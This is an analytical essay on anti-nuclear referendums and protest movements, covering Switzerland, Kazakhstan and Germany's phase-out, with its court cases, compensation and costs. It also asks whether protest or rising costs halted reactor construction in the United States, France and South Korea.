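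Within weeks of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the Swiss government decided not to replace the country's five reactors when they reached the end of their lives. The Green Party wanted fixed closing dates, and its initiative would have limited each reactor to 45 years. Three would have closed within a year of the vote and the last in 2029, according to *Trotz breiter Ablehnung der Atomkraft* (Strasser 2020).

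On 27 November 2016, 54.2% of Swiss voters rejected an initiative to phase out nuclear power on a fixed timetable. Yet 76% of voters, including 63% of those who voted no, wanted a Switzerland without nuclear power, according to *Zusammenfassung der VOTO-Studie zur eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 27. November 2016* (Lutz and Lebert, 2017). The timetable was the main objection, and 82% of those who voted no agreed that it was unrealistic. In *Popular Initiative "For an orderly withdrawal from the nuclear energy programme"*, the Swiss Federal Council had warned that foreign coal stations would supply much of the missing power and that taxpayers might have to compensate the nuclear plants' owners.

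Six months later, 58.2% of voters accepted an energy law that banned new reactors but let the existing ones run as long as they were safe. In *Zusammenfassung der VOTO-Studie zur eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 21. Mai 2017*, Tresch, Lebert and colleagues (2017) found that 78% of voters now considered the timetable feasible. The government has since moved to lift the ban.

The law also had broader support than the initiative. Burger (2019), in *Langer Abschied von der Kernkraft mit neuer Strategie und neuem Gesetz*, lists most of the national parties and the small-business federation among its backers. The machinery and metal industries opposed it, and Economiesuisse took no position. Opponents said it would cost a family of four 3,200 francs a year, while supporters expected 40 francs per household. Because the law also promoted renewable energy, the result reflected more than voters'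 views on reactors. Among yes voters, 38% named nuclear power as their main reason, and about a third named the environment.

### Kazakhstan in 2024

National votes on nuclear power are rarer outside the West, though Taiwan held one in 2025. On 6 October 2024 Kazakhstan asked its citizens whether they agreed with building a nuclear station. Interfax's *NPP construction in Kazakhstan backed by 71.12% of voters* (2024) gives the final count as 5,561,937 votes in favour (71.12%) and 2,045,271 against (26.15%). Turnout was 63%, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan referendum backs new nuclear energy*.

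These figures are weak evidence of what Kazakhs wanted. *Kazakhstan's Nuclear Future Depends on More Than a Referendum* (Charyyeva and Pan, 2024) calls the vote "tightly controlled" and traces much of the country's traditional caution about nuclear power to Soviet nuclear weapons tests there. *Nuclear referendum disheartens Kazakhstan's opposition* (Mazorenko, Kurmangazinova and colleagues, 2024) describes widespread violations at the polls and serious doubts among observers about the result.

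### Which proposals succeeded

The table gives the share of votes that went to the anti-nuclear side. Proposals to close working reactors usually covered new ones as well.

| Vote | Reactors at stake | Last major accident | Campaign money, where known | Result for opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, June 1976 | Working | None | $7m for nuclear power, $1m against | Lost, 32.5% |
| Six US states, Nov. 1976 | New | None | – | Lost all six |
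| Hawaii and Montana, 1978 | New | None | – | Won both |
| Austria, 1978 | New (finished but not started) | None | Far more for nuclear power | Won, 50.5% |
| Switzerland, Feb. 1979 | New | None | Utilities spent heavily | Lost, 48.8% |
| Switzerland, May 1979 | New | Three Mile Island, 2 months | – | Milder law passed, 68.9% |
| Sweden, 1980 | Working | Three Mile Island, 1 year | – | Lost, 38.7% |
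| Maine, 1980 | Working | Three Mile Island, 1½ years | – | Lost |
| Switzerland, 1984 | New | Three Mile Island, 5½ years | – | Lost, 45% |
| Italy, 1987 (siting) | New | Chernobyl, 1½ years | – | Won, 80.6% |
| Sacramento, 1988 | Working | Chernobyl, 2 years | – | Lost, 49.6% |
| Sacramento, 1989 | Working | Chernobyl, 3 years | $1m for nuclear power, $250,000 against | Won, 53.4% |
| Switzerland, 1990 (moratorium) | New | Chernobyl, 4 years | – | Won, 54.5% |
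| Switzerland, 1990 (phase-out) | Working | Chernobyl, 4 years | – | Lost, 47.1% |
| Switzerland, 2003 (moratorium) | New | Chernobyl, 17 years | Economiesuisse spent 12–15m francs | Lost, 41.6% |
| Switzerland, 2003 (phase-out) | Working | Chernobyl, 17 years | As above | Lost, 33.7% |
| Switzerland, 2016 | Working | Fukushima, 5½ years | – | Lost, 45.8% |
| Switzerland, 2017 | New | Fukushima, 6 years | – | Won, 58.2% |
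| Kazakhstan, 2024 | New | Fukushima, 13 years | – | Lost, 26.2% |

Opponents won six of sixteen votes on new reactors and one of eight on working ones, leaving out the Swiss law of May 1979, which the industry also supported. That fits the lower cost of a ban on new reactors, but the numbers are small. If the seven victories had fallen at random among the 24 votes, opponents would have won at most one of the votes on working reactors about a fifth of the time. The votes were also not independent, since six of the defeats over new reactors came on a single day in 1976.

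The Swiss pairs are more convincing. In 1990 and again in 2003, the same people voted on a moratorium and a phase-out on the same day, with the government against both, and the moratorium's share of the vote was seven or eight points higher. The gap between 2016 and 2017 was over twelve points, but the government opposed the 2016 proposal and supported the 2017 one. The less strict proposal did better in all three comparisons, but they all come from one country that has long voted on such matters.

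Accidents seem to help opponents of nuclear power, but are neither necessary nor sufficient for them to win. Opponents won three of the five votes held within five years of Chernobyl and only four of the other nineteen. Three of those four wins came before Three Mile Island, and opponents lost in Sweden and Maine soon after it. The effect of money is harder to judge, since the nuclear side had far more of it in California, Austria and Sacramento but won only in California.

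The list also makes the movement look more successful than it was, because it leaves out some defeats. It includes nine American defeats from before Sacramento closed its reactor, while Energy Economist counted fifteen. Even a complete list would cover only the places that held a vote, and people usually had a reason for holding one. Kreisky called Austria's because he expected to win, and the Italian campaigners began collecting signatures while Chernobyl was in the news. Germany closed more reactors than Italy, Sweden and Sacramento together, but never held a national vote on them.

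## Germany from 1975 to 2023 and a phase-out without a referendum

German opponents of nuclear power began by fighting individual building sites. An early lawsuit failed to stop the reactor at Würgassen, on the river Weser, but in that case the Federal Administrative Court ruled in 1972 that public safety came before the promotion of nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1959 had given the two aims equal weight. The historian Radkau (2011) thinks the ruling gave opponents a strong legal tool, though they still had to go to court to use it.

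They used it at Wyhl, a village near the French border. The state government of Baden-Württemberg wanted to industrialise the Upper Rhine valley and power the new factories with reactors, according to Archivnachrichten's *Ein Meilenstein der Umweltbewegung* (2024). Local winegrowers and farmers feared for their health and their produce, and students and scientists from nearby Freiburg joined them.

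Preparatory work began on 17 February 1975, and several hundred people occupied the site the next day. Two days later, 650 police officers cleared it with water cannon, although the occupiers had not been violent. The operation made national news and won the protesters much sympathy. On 23 February a crowd of 25,000 to 28,000, some of them from France and Switzerland, retook the site, and the police did not try to clear it again.

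### What stopped the reactor at Wyhl

On 21 March 1975 the administrative court in Freiburg cancelled the partial building permit. Under an agreement signed in Offenburg in January 1976, the state government and the power company dropped their legal action against the occupiers, halted construction for the time being and ordered more expert reports. In return the citizens' groups gave up illegal protests and promised to rely on the courts.

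In March 1977 the Freiburg court ruled that the company could build only if it enclosed the reactor in "burst protection", a shell that would hold in radioactive material even if every other safety system failed. The idea came from a dispute within industry. The chemical company BASF had planned its own reactor on the edge of Ludwigshafen. The power company RWE, which was planning a huge nuclear station nearby, pointed out to the government that the Americans no longer built reactors so close to large cities. The government first demanded burst protection from BASF and then vetoed the project. The Freiburg judges reasoned that farmers on the Upper Rhine had the same right to protection as people in Ludwigshafen.

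Burst protection would have made the station much more expensive, and Radkau writes that the company lost interest. A higher court in Mannheim allowed construction in 1982, but two years later the state premier, Lothar Späth, said the state no longer needed the reactor. Löser (2012), in a history from the campaigners' side, dates the end of the project to 1994.

According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, the 1977 ruling rested on design flaws, not public opposition. But the opponents had challenged the design in court, and their occupation of the site had kept the builders away until the first ruling. By the time the company had permission to build, seven years had passed and the state government no longer wanted the electricity. Wyhl is therefore a case of delay, which the protesters achieved first by occupying the site and then by going to court.

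Protests failed at Brokdorf and Grohnde, where demonstrators fought the police at the construction fence in 1977. The fighting fascinated the media but did not win the courts' sympathy, and it frightened away the farmers who had made the alliance at Wyhl possible. The companies finished both reactors, and Brokdorf ran from 1986 until the end of 2021.

### From Gorleben to the federal government

The movement won its biggest early victory over the industry's plan for Gorleben, in Lower Saxony, where it wanted to build the world's largest plant for reprocessing used fuel. Experts from several countries debated the project in Hannover at the end of March 1979, as the Three Mile Island accident unfolded. About 200,000 people demonstrated in Hannover and Bonn after the accident, according to Clean Energy Wire's *The history behind Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2021). Ernst Albrecht, the conservative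 state premier, then withdrew the original plan because he could not get it through politically.

The project's manager compared the decision to Cannae, the battle in which Hannibal destroyed a Roman army. Others in the energy business later joked that they should thank their opponents for saving them from the worst investment in history. If the investment would have been that bad, the protesters at Gorleben destroyed very little commercial value.

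A parliamentary commission of inquiry into future nuclear policy began work the same spring. Its members eventually agreed that Germany could choose between several energy policies, some with reactors and some without. Its report had almost no immediate effect, but Radkau considers it a milestone because politicians had previously treated nuclear power as a necessity.

Germany did not start building any new reactors after 1982. AI Impacts attributes this to rising regulatory costs, which were lower than in the United States but high enough to stop new projects. The last new station entered service in 1989, according to World Nuclear News' *A guide*.

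The anti-nuclear movement helped create the Greens, who became a national party in 1980 and entered the federal parliament, the Bundestag, in 1983. In December 1985 Joschka Fischer became the first Green minister in a German state, as environment minister of Hesse. When the Chernobyl accident happened four months later, Fischer had exact radiation measurements published promptly, and other states did the same. French officials, meanwhile, became a standing joke for seeming to believe that the fallout had stopped at the border. Most Germans, including most engineers, now rejected nuclear power.

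Mutz's *Volkshochschule Wyhler Wald* cites the sociologist Dieter Rucht's view that Wyhl, not Chernobyl, marks the crisis of West German nuclear policy. Chernobyl turned a majority of West Germans against nuclear power, but the same radioactive cloud passed over France, which kept building reactors. By 1986 the German opponents already had local organisations, experience in court and a party in parliament. Radkau thinks they succeeded because protesters, media, judges, officials and scientists influenced one another. France and Japan also had protesters, but much less of this interaction.

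### The agreement of 2000 and the extension of 2010

The Social Democrats and the Greens formed a federal government in 1998, when Germany had 19 working reactors. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder negotiated with the power companies instead of ordering the reactors to close. They reached an agreement in 2000, which became law in April 2002.

The agreement gave each reactor an allowance of kilowatt-hours, based on an assumed operating life of 32 years, and the reactor had to close once it had used them up. Owners could transfer allowances from older reactors to newer ones, which let them close their least profitable reactors early and run better ones for longer. On these assumptions the last reactor would close in about 2022, but the law set no final date. A reactor that stood idle kept its allowance, so a company that hoped for a friendlier government had a reason to use its allowance slowly.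 The law also banned new reactors.

RWE received an allowance even for Mülheim-Kärlich, a reactor that had closed in 1988 because of problems with its building permit. In return, it dropped a claim for damages against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate and gave up trying to license the plant.

Two reactors, Stade and Obrigheim, closed in 2003 and 2005. The Christian Democrats and their leader, Angela Merkel, called the agreement a "destruction of national property" and promised to revoke it. After winning the 2009 election with the Free Democrats, they partly did so through a law of December 2010, which kept the phase-out but gave seven older reactors eight more years and the other ten 14 more. Merkel's government described nuclear power as a "bridging technology" that Germany would need until renewable energy could replace it. About 40,000 people had protested in Berlin that autumn.

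The extension was worth roughly €56 billion to the companies. The 17 reactors produced about 140 billion kilowatt-hours in 2010, so an average of 12 more years would have added nearly 1,700 billion. The €56 billion figure values that output at about 3.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, the rate the government and the companies agreed on in 2021 for lost production. It is a rough estimate because it ignores the delay before the companies would have earned the money and a new tax on nuclear fuel, through which the government meant to take a share of the profits.

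The companies kept that gain for about three months, even though it was in law and the governing parties were on their side. If the commercial-value claim were correct, a gain that large should have been safe.

### March to July 2011

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear station in Japan, and three reactor cores melted down. The next day about 60,000 people formed a 45-kilometre human chain from Stuttgart to the reactors at Neckarwestheim. The organisers had planned it before the accident to protest against the extension.

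Merkel's government began the nuclear moratorium on 14 March by suspending the extension for three months. A day later it took the seven oldest reactors off the grid for the same period. According to Adamski, Merkel called Fukushima a turning point for the world. Polls at the time found that about 80% of Germans opposed the extension.

Baden-Württemberg, the state where Wyhl lies, was due to vote on 27 March. The Christian Democrats had governed it for 58 years. About 250,000 people demonstrated in German cities the day before the election. The Christian Democrats remained the largest party, but the Greens and Social Democrats together won a majority, and the state got Germany's first Green premier.

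Fear of losing the election may have led the government to declare the moratorium, but the result cannot have, because it came twelve days later. In one poll, 71% of Germans thought the government's change of mind was an election tactic. If it was, it failed, and the defeat showed Merkel's party that it might lose elsewhere if it went back to the extension after the three months ended.

Merkel also appointed an ethics commission under Klaus Töpfer, a former environment minister, and Matthias Kleiner, the head of Germany's main research funding body. Its 17 members included bishops, professors, a union leader and a chemical industry executive, but nobody from the power companies. Engineers could estimate the likelihood of an accident, but the commission had to judge whether Germany should accept the risk at all. At the end of May, it advised that the country could give up nuclear power within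 a decade.

The government announced almost at once that it would phase out nuclear power by 2022. Its bill permanently closed eight reactors, the seven from the moratorium and one more, and set a closing date for each of the other nine. Over 80% of the Bundestag voted for it on 30 June 2011. The Left Party voted against it, but only because it wanted a faster exit and a constitutional ban. The law is dated 31 July 2011.

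The phase-out Germany adopted in 2011 was close to the law of 2002, under which the last reactor would also have closed in about 2022. People outside Germany often describe it as a panic, which fits the speed of the decisions in March better than their result. Because of Fukushima, the government ended a three-month-old extension of reactor lifetimes, brought forward the closure of some older reactors and replaced flexible allowances with fixed dates. Without the accident, the extension would probably have lasted at least until the next federal election, in 2013. It might not have survived a change of government, because the Social Democrats and Greens had opposed it.

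### How the companies fought back

Three of the four big power companies, E.ON, RWE and the Swedish state-owned Vattenfall, challenged the 2011 law in the Federal Constitutional Court through their nuclear subsidiaries, arguing that it violated their right to property. A state-owned company cannot normally claim such rights, but the court made an exception for Vattenfall because a foreign government has no other way to defend its interests inside the German state.

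*The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), published by the Federal Constitutional Court, summarises the court's judgment of 6 December 2016. The court found that the law was not an expropriation, which would have required compensation, because neither the state nor anyone else had acquired the reactors or the right to run them. The law only limited what the owners could do with their property. Such a limit still has to be proportionate, and the court applied that test to each of the companies' losses separately.

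Parliament could cancel the extra 2010 allowances without paying for them. The companies had received them through a political decision, not earned them, and had not had time to make lasting adjustments to the longer reactor lifetimes. The 2002 allowances had much stronger protection because they compensated companies for losing the right to run reactors indefinitely. RWE and Vattenfall could not use all of their 2002 allowances before the fixed closing dates, so the state had to find a remedy. It also had to settle with companies that had invested in their reactors between 8 December 2010 and 16 March 2011, while the government was encouraging them to expect longer lifetimes.

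The companies had objected that Fukushima revealed no new danger in German reactors. The judges accepted this but held that, when a high-risk technology depends on public acceptance, parliament may give weight to an event that changes only people's awareness of the risk. Public fear could therefore help to justify a law that cost the companies billions.

Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, just after the court's deadline. The law was to take effect once the European Commission approved it or issued a binding statement that it did not need approval, but the Commission's competition department sent only an informal letter. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) concluded that the law had therefore never come into force. It also rejected the law's contents, because the companies would have had to try to sell their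 unused allowances to competitors before they could claim compensation, without knowing in advance which terms they would have to accept.

Unlike the German companies, Vattenfall could also bring a claim under the Energy Charter Treaty, an international agreement that lets foreign energy investors sue governments directly. In 2012 it sought about €4.7 billion before an arbitration tribunal at the World Bank's centre for investment disputes in Washington. The tribunal never ruled on the claim, because in March 2021 the government and all four companies agreed to a settlement that ended every lawsuit over the phase-out.

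| Company | Compensation in 2021 (million euros) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425 | Unused allowances |
| RWE | 880 | Unused allowances, and some wasted investment |
| EnBW | 80 | Wasted investment |
| E.ON | 42.5 | Wasted investment |
| Total | 2,427.5 | |

Vattenfall got under a third of what it had asked for in Washington. The whole settlement was about 4% of the €56 billion that the extension would have been worth at the same price per kilowatt-hour. The German companies lost most of what they had gained in 2010 and received nothing for it, so Germany is better evidence against the commercial-value claim than Sweden, where the state compensated the owner of Barsebäck in full.

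The companies did better against the tax on nuclear fuel. According to Gleiss Lutz, a law firm that acted for E.ON, the Constitutional Court struck down the tax in April 2017 and the state had to repay what it had collected. The repayment was roughly €6.3 billion before interest, over twice the later compensation for the phase-out, but it did not give the companies back any years of operation.

### The last three reactors

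In early 2022 three reactors, Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2, were still running and were due to close at the end of the year. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February, and the shortage of Russian gas that followed, reopened the debate over closing them. Germany had relied on gas, along with renewable energy, to replace coal and nuclear power. In March the finance minister, Christian Lindner of the Free Democrats, said he was open to discussing keeping the reactors running longer.

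The Free Democrats wanted to run all three reactors into 2024. The Greens, their coalition partners, would agree only to keep two in reserve over the winter. In October Chancellor Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat, overruled both parties and decided that all three would run until mid-April 2023 (World Nuclear Association, *Nuclear Power in Germany*). They closed on 15 April.

The Conversation, in an article sympathetic to the phase-out, cites a survey from 2022, during the energy crisis, in which 78% of Germans supported extending the reactors' operation until summer 2023, but 52% opposed building new ones. A year after the closures, 51.6% thought they had come too early. An industry insider told The Conversation that talk of a return to nuclear power was "delusional", because investors had lost money too often when policy changed. Chancellor Friedrich Merz took up the question again in 2026.

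Germany was short of gas, yet it delayed the closure by only three and a half months. By then the reactors supplied just 5% or so of German electricity, and their owners had spent more than a decade preparing to close them. If the gas crisis had come in 2011, when 17 reactors supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity, the owners would have had a much stronger case for keeping them open.

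### What the closures cost in money and lives

The best-known estimate of the phase-out's costs comes from *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, by the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha. It appeared as a working paper in 2019 and in revised form in the Journal of the European Economic Association in 2022. People often quote the total from the 2019 version, which is higher.

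Germany burned less coal in some years after 2011 than before, but wind and solar power were growing, fuel prices were changing and demand varied, so comparing years cannot isolate the effect of closing reactors. Both studies therefore needed a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened if the reactors had kept running.

The researchers trained a machine-learning program on hourly records from German power stations to predict each station's output from electricity demand, coal and gas prices, renewable output and transmission limits. As Deschenes explains in *Out of phase*, they then used it to predict every station's output with the closures and with the reactors still running. The difference between the two is the effect of the phase-out. In the published version, which used data from 2010 to 2019, coal-fired stations and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear electricity,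 even after the researchers allowed for faster investment in renewables.

| Yearly effect of the closures | Estimate |
|---|---|
| **2019 working paper** | |
| Higher operating costs | $1.6 billion |
| Damage from carbon emissions | $1.8 billion |
| Deaths from air pollution | 1,100 |
| Benefit from less waste and lower accident risk | $0.2 billion |
| Total cost | About $12 billion |
| **2022 published version** | |
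| Cost, mostly from deaths due to air pollution | €3–8 billion |

AI Impacts quotes the first four figures. Subtracting the operating and carbon costs from the total leaves about $8.6 billion for 1,100 deaths, or nearly $8 million per death. Most of the total therefore depends on the number of deaths attributed to coal smoke and the value placed on preventing each one. The operating costs, the closest figure here to the commercial value Germany gave up, were about an eighth of the total.

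The carbon figure may be too high, because the European Union limits the number of emissions permits available to power stations. If German coal stations use more permits, fewer remain for everyone else, so the closures may have moved some emissions instead of adding to them. This objection is weakened by the fact that companies had more permits than they needed at the time. It also does not apply to the deaths, since air pollution from coal stations harms the people who live nearby.

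A more serious problem is that the counterfactual keeps the reactors running throughout the period, as the 2010 extension would have allowed. Under the 2002 law, several of the older ones would have used up their allowances before 2019 anyway. The estimate fairly measures what Germany lost by not keeping its reactors, but it overstates what Merkel's government added in 2011 to a phase-out that was already law.

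Supporters of the closures can also argue that the study puts too low a cost on accidents. Suppose, for illustration, that a major accident in Germany would cost €500 billion. To justify a cost of €3 to 8 billion a year, the closures would have to prevent one such accident every 60 to 170 years. That is a very high rate for about half of one country's reactors, most of them in good repair. Someone who expected an accident to cost several trillion euros, or who objected to the risk regardless of cost, could still prefer the closures.

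The growth of renewable energy is a better argument for the anti-nuclear movement. Campaigners promoted wind and solar power as the alternative to reactors from the 1970s, and the government that negotiated the phase-out also passed the laws that funded them. According to The Conversation, renewables rose from 6.3% of German electricity consumption in 2000 to 51.8% in 2023. That gain of about 45 percentage points is larger than nuclear power's entire share in 2000, which Clean Energy Wire puts at 29.5% of generation. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha allow for extra investment in renewables after 2011, but without an anti-nuclear movement Germany might also have built fewer wind farms before then, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how many fewer.

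The Conversation also gives a favourable account of the last closures. In March 2023, the month before, Germany generated 53% of its electricity from renewables, 25% from coal, 17% from gas and 5% from nuclear power. A year later the shares were 60%, 24%, 16% and zero. Coal use was at a 60-year low and energy prices were falling, so the predicted shortages and price rises had not occurred.

These figures show that Germany could manage without its last three reactors, but not that closing them had no downside. If the reactors had still supplied 5% of the electricity in March 2024, renewables could have replaced coal instead of nuclear power, and coal's share might have been 19%. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha compare the earlier closures with what would have happened if those reactors had stayed open, and comparing two months a year apart is no substitute for that.

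The 2011 shutdown's effect on electricity prices was clearest at first. *Nonparametric Testing for Differences in Electricity Prices* (2017) compared hourly wholesale prices shortly before and after the shutdown, controlling for temperature and the prices of coal, gas and carbon permits. Its benchmark model gave a slightly larger effect than Grossi, Heim and Waterson had found earlier using two years on either side. The explanation given in the study is that the market had less time to adjust. Households would have found the effect hard to see on their bills, because taxes and surcharges make up a large part of German retail prices. The World Nuclear Association says that Germany has some of the highest retail prices in Europe but some of the lowest wholesale prices.

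In a 2015 survey that Deschenes cites, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. Deschenes suggests that many remembered the fear after Chernobyl, whereas hardly anyone can trace a death to a particular coal station. The companies' losses were easier to count, but they fell on shareholders, and the compensation was about €30 per person in Germany.

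## Whether protest or cost stopped reactor building

The usual objection to these cases is that reactors had become a bad investment by about 1980, and that the anti-nuclear movement took credit for a halt in construction that was due to cost. If so, voters and governments gave up something that was no longer worth much, and nuclear power is not a counterexample to the claim that societies don't give up commercially valuable technologies.

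The objection is most convincing for the United States. It had more reactors than any other country, and utilities stopped ordering new ones even though the federal government never banned them.

### Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

American electricity use grew by about 7% a year from around 1960 until the early 1970s. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to around 3%, according to Koomey and Hultman's 2011 post on Koomey's website (*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*). At 7% a year, demand almost doubles in ten years, while at 3% it grows by about a third. A utility that had planned for 7% growth therefore needed little more than a third of the extra capacity in its plans.

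Many utilities kept building anyway because they expected fast growth to return. They usually aim for 15 to 20% more capacity than they need at the busiest time of the year. This reserve rose to 27% in 1974 and 35% in 1975, and stayed at 30% or more until 1984. Interest rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, which hurt reactors more than other power stations because of their high upfront costs.

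American utilities placed their last reactor order for decades in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, and later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40% of all U.S. cancellations came before the accident, a figure Hultman and Koomey (2013) repeated in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

Reactors were also becoming much more expensive. Researchers usually compare their overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction. Palladium's *How America Lost the Atomic Age*, a pro-nuclear essay, gives overnight costs of around $1,000 per kilowatt for the cheaper reactors of the late 1960s and close to $2,500 for those finished just before the accident. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, a newsletter essay, gives nearly $11,000 for plants finished after the accident. Stations completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s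 150 to 200 months was routine.

The anti-nuclear movement could still be partly responsible, since it was active before Three Mile Island. AI Impacts notes that local protests stopped a planned reactor at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s. The early cancellations show that the accident did not start the decline, but earlier lawsuits and safety rules could have contributed to it. The spare capacity is better evidence for the market explanation, because protesters did not cause the oil shocks.

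Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* that the Three Mile Island accident mattered more than cost. Utilities cancelled 32 partly built reactors between 1980 and 1984, compared with only three before the accident. A company that abandons a half-built reactor loses whatever it has spent, so it needs a strong reason. But interest rates were also very high in those years, and there was a great deal of spare capacity, so the timing fits either explanation.

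Poberejsky and Gex also compared the United States with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble it before the accident. They estimate that the country could have had about 200 more reactors today without the accident. This is hard to believe, because orders had almost stopped before it happened. A related calculation in the paper implies that reactors would also have become about three times as powerful.

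### How opponents could make reactors expensive

Defenders of nuclear power reply that the anti-nuclear movement helped turn the market against nuclear power. Palladium quotes Michael McCloskey, head of the Sierra Club, a large American environmental group, as saying in 1974 that its campaign would justify more regulation and "add to the cost of the industry". The quote shows that McCloskey intended to raise the industry's costs, but not whether the campaign did so.

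Court cases offer clearer evidence that opponents delayed reactors. In 1971 a citizens' group won a lawsuit over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and the judges told the Atomic Energy Commission to properly consider each plant's environmental effects. The Commission suspended licensing while it rewrote its procedures, which delayed plants already under construction. At Diablo Canyon in California, opponents held large protests and intervened through several state agencies. The plant started about a decade later than planned, according to Benson's *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2019).

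The cost of a delay depends on the interest rate. In this invented example, a company spends the same amount each year on building a reactor and repays none of its loans until the reactor starts running. The table shows how much interest adds to the overnight cost.

| Interest rate | Built in 5 years | Built in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 37% |
| 10% | 30% | 93% |

Doubling the interest rate alone adds 16 percentage points, and the longer building time alone adds 23. Together they add 79, about twice the sum of their separate effects. Even if protesters had caused the whole delay and the market had caused the whole rise in interest rates, about half of the extra cost would still come from the combination of the two.

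Protesters did not cause all of the delay. Koomey and Hultman think some utilities slowed construction because they had no immediate use for the electricity. In the rush of the late 1960s and early 1970s, companies had also started building reactors with as little as 10% of the design complete, which made expensive changes almost certain.

### How much of the cost came from regulation

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed study of the American cost increase. They split the cost of one standard Westinghouse design into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs such as engineering offices, site supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72% of the increase, and the reactor's materials, equipment and construction labour for the rest. According to the US government's cost database, indirect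 costs rose because of a growing number of safety rules, redesign during construction, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale.

To estimate the effect of regulation more precisely, the researchers modelled the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of the increase to safety inspections and quality controls that interrupted the work. About another 30% came from research and development, including a new design with a much thicker steel shell. The remaining 40% came from declining performance on site that regulation did not directly cause, such as crews waiting for tools and materials.

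The 30% probably understates the overall effect of regulation, because safety was also one reason for the new design. But it should not be applied to a whole reactor, because the containment building's materials and labour made up only 3 to 4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987.

Protesters were not responsible for every regulation either. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry station in Alabama burned a room full of cables, and the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, accepts that such experience justified at least some of the new rules. It also warns that the effects of regulation are hard to separate from those of bad management and design. To blame the movement for a cost increase, one has to show that a rule caused it and that the regulator would not have made the rule without public pressure.

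Benson came closer to measuring local political pressure by comparing the costs of about 110 nuclear and 116 coal-fired units in different American states. Both kinds of plant faced the same oil shocks and interest rates, but many environmentalists in the 1970s preferred coal to nuclear power. If local politics affected costs, it should have raised them more for reactors than for coal plants.

Reactors cost about 21% more and took about 8% longer to build in states whose policies were more liberal by one standard deviation, a typical gap between states. Coal plants showed no clear difference. Reactors also cost more where more people had said in a 1973 survey that the government spent too little on the environment.

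However, the number of registered environmental groups in a state had no clear effect. Benson had no direct measure of opposition to each reactor, so the results show the influence of state politics better than the influence of campaigners. The 21% is also small compared with a national increase of several hundred per cent. Federal rules applied in every state, so a comparison between states cannot detect their effect.

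### France and South Korea

France went through the same oil shocks and kept building. According to AI Impacts, the government announced its large reactor programme of the 1970s without public or parliamentary debate, and significant protests achieved much less than in other countries. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* gives typical building times of 65 to 90 months for France's standard 900-megawatt reactors. Costs rose only modestly within that series, and rose more when France moved to more complicated designs.

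France kept building reactors despite an oil shock and expensive credit, so those conditions did not have to end reactor building. This does not show that protest made the difference in the United States, because France also built the same design repeatedly. But that advantage is hard to separate from the limited power of French opponents, because a design is much easier to repeat when opponents cannot force changes during construction.

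Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, including France and South Korea, and found that the trends differed greatly between countries. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that the study used overnight costs, which leave out interest, and ignored problems with the French data. The first objection is serious because much of the cost of a delay is interest. But leaving out interest probably makes the difference between American and French costs look too small, because American reactors took much longer to build.

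Nordhaus returned to the dispute in 2024, in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, and observed that the two sides had swapped arguments. Some supporters of nuclear power now deny that regulation made it much more expensive, because they want to defend the current rules, while some opponents say it did.

South Korea is the main exception to rising costs. AI Impacts puts its construction costs at about a quarter of the American level. Benson cites research that attributes this to central control, with the atomic energy office directly under the president and a single company in charge of the programme. Later political reforms gave local politicians more power, and Yonggwang county used it to cancel the permits for new reactors, which delayed a start planned for December 1995.

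This evidence is useful because the country, the industry and the site stayed the same while local government became stronger. The cost figures are less reliable. Eash-Gates and colleagues point out that there are hardly any independently checked cost data for South Korea, Japan or China, although all three have built reactors faster than the world median since 1990.

Japan dealt with local opposition through a national scheme that paid towns, farmers and fishermen near new nuclear stations. A 1983 Italian law offered towns similar payments until voters repealed that provision in a referendum.

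### Which political systems gave protesters influence

*Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), by the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt, is the classic comparison of anti-nuclear movements. It covers France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany, and classifies each country by how easily outsiders could influence policy and how easily the government could carry out its decisions.

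| | Government could carry out its plans easily | Government had difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Open to outsiders** | Sweden: the movement won some changes in policy | United States: delay and stalemate |
| **Closed to outsiders** | France: the movement won very little | West Germany: delay and stalemate |

In the countries in the right-hand column, opponents could make reactors slow and expensive to build without persuading the government to give them up. Protest then works by raising costs, so protest and cost are not rival explanations. But the four countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this, and West Germany's stalemate did not last.

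In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb criticizes most of this research for covering the same four countries and leaving out public opinion and conflict among politicians. Kolb compared 18 wealthy democracies before Chernobyl and tried to explain the gap between the nuclear capacity each had planned and what it built. Kolb scored each country's movement on local resistance and mass protest, and its political system on openness, based on features such as federalism, referendums and courts that can overrule the government.

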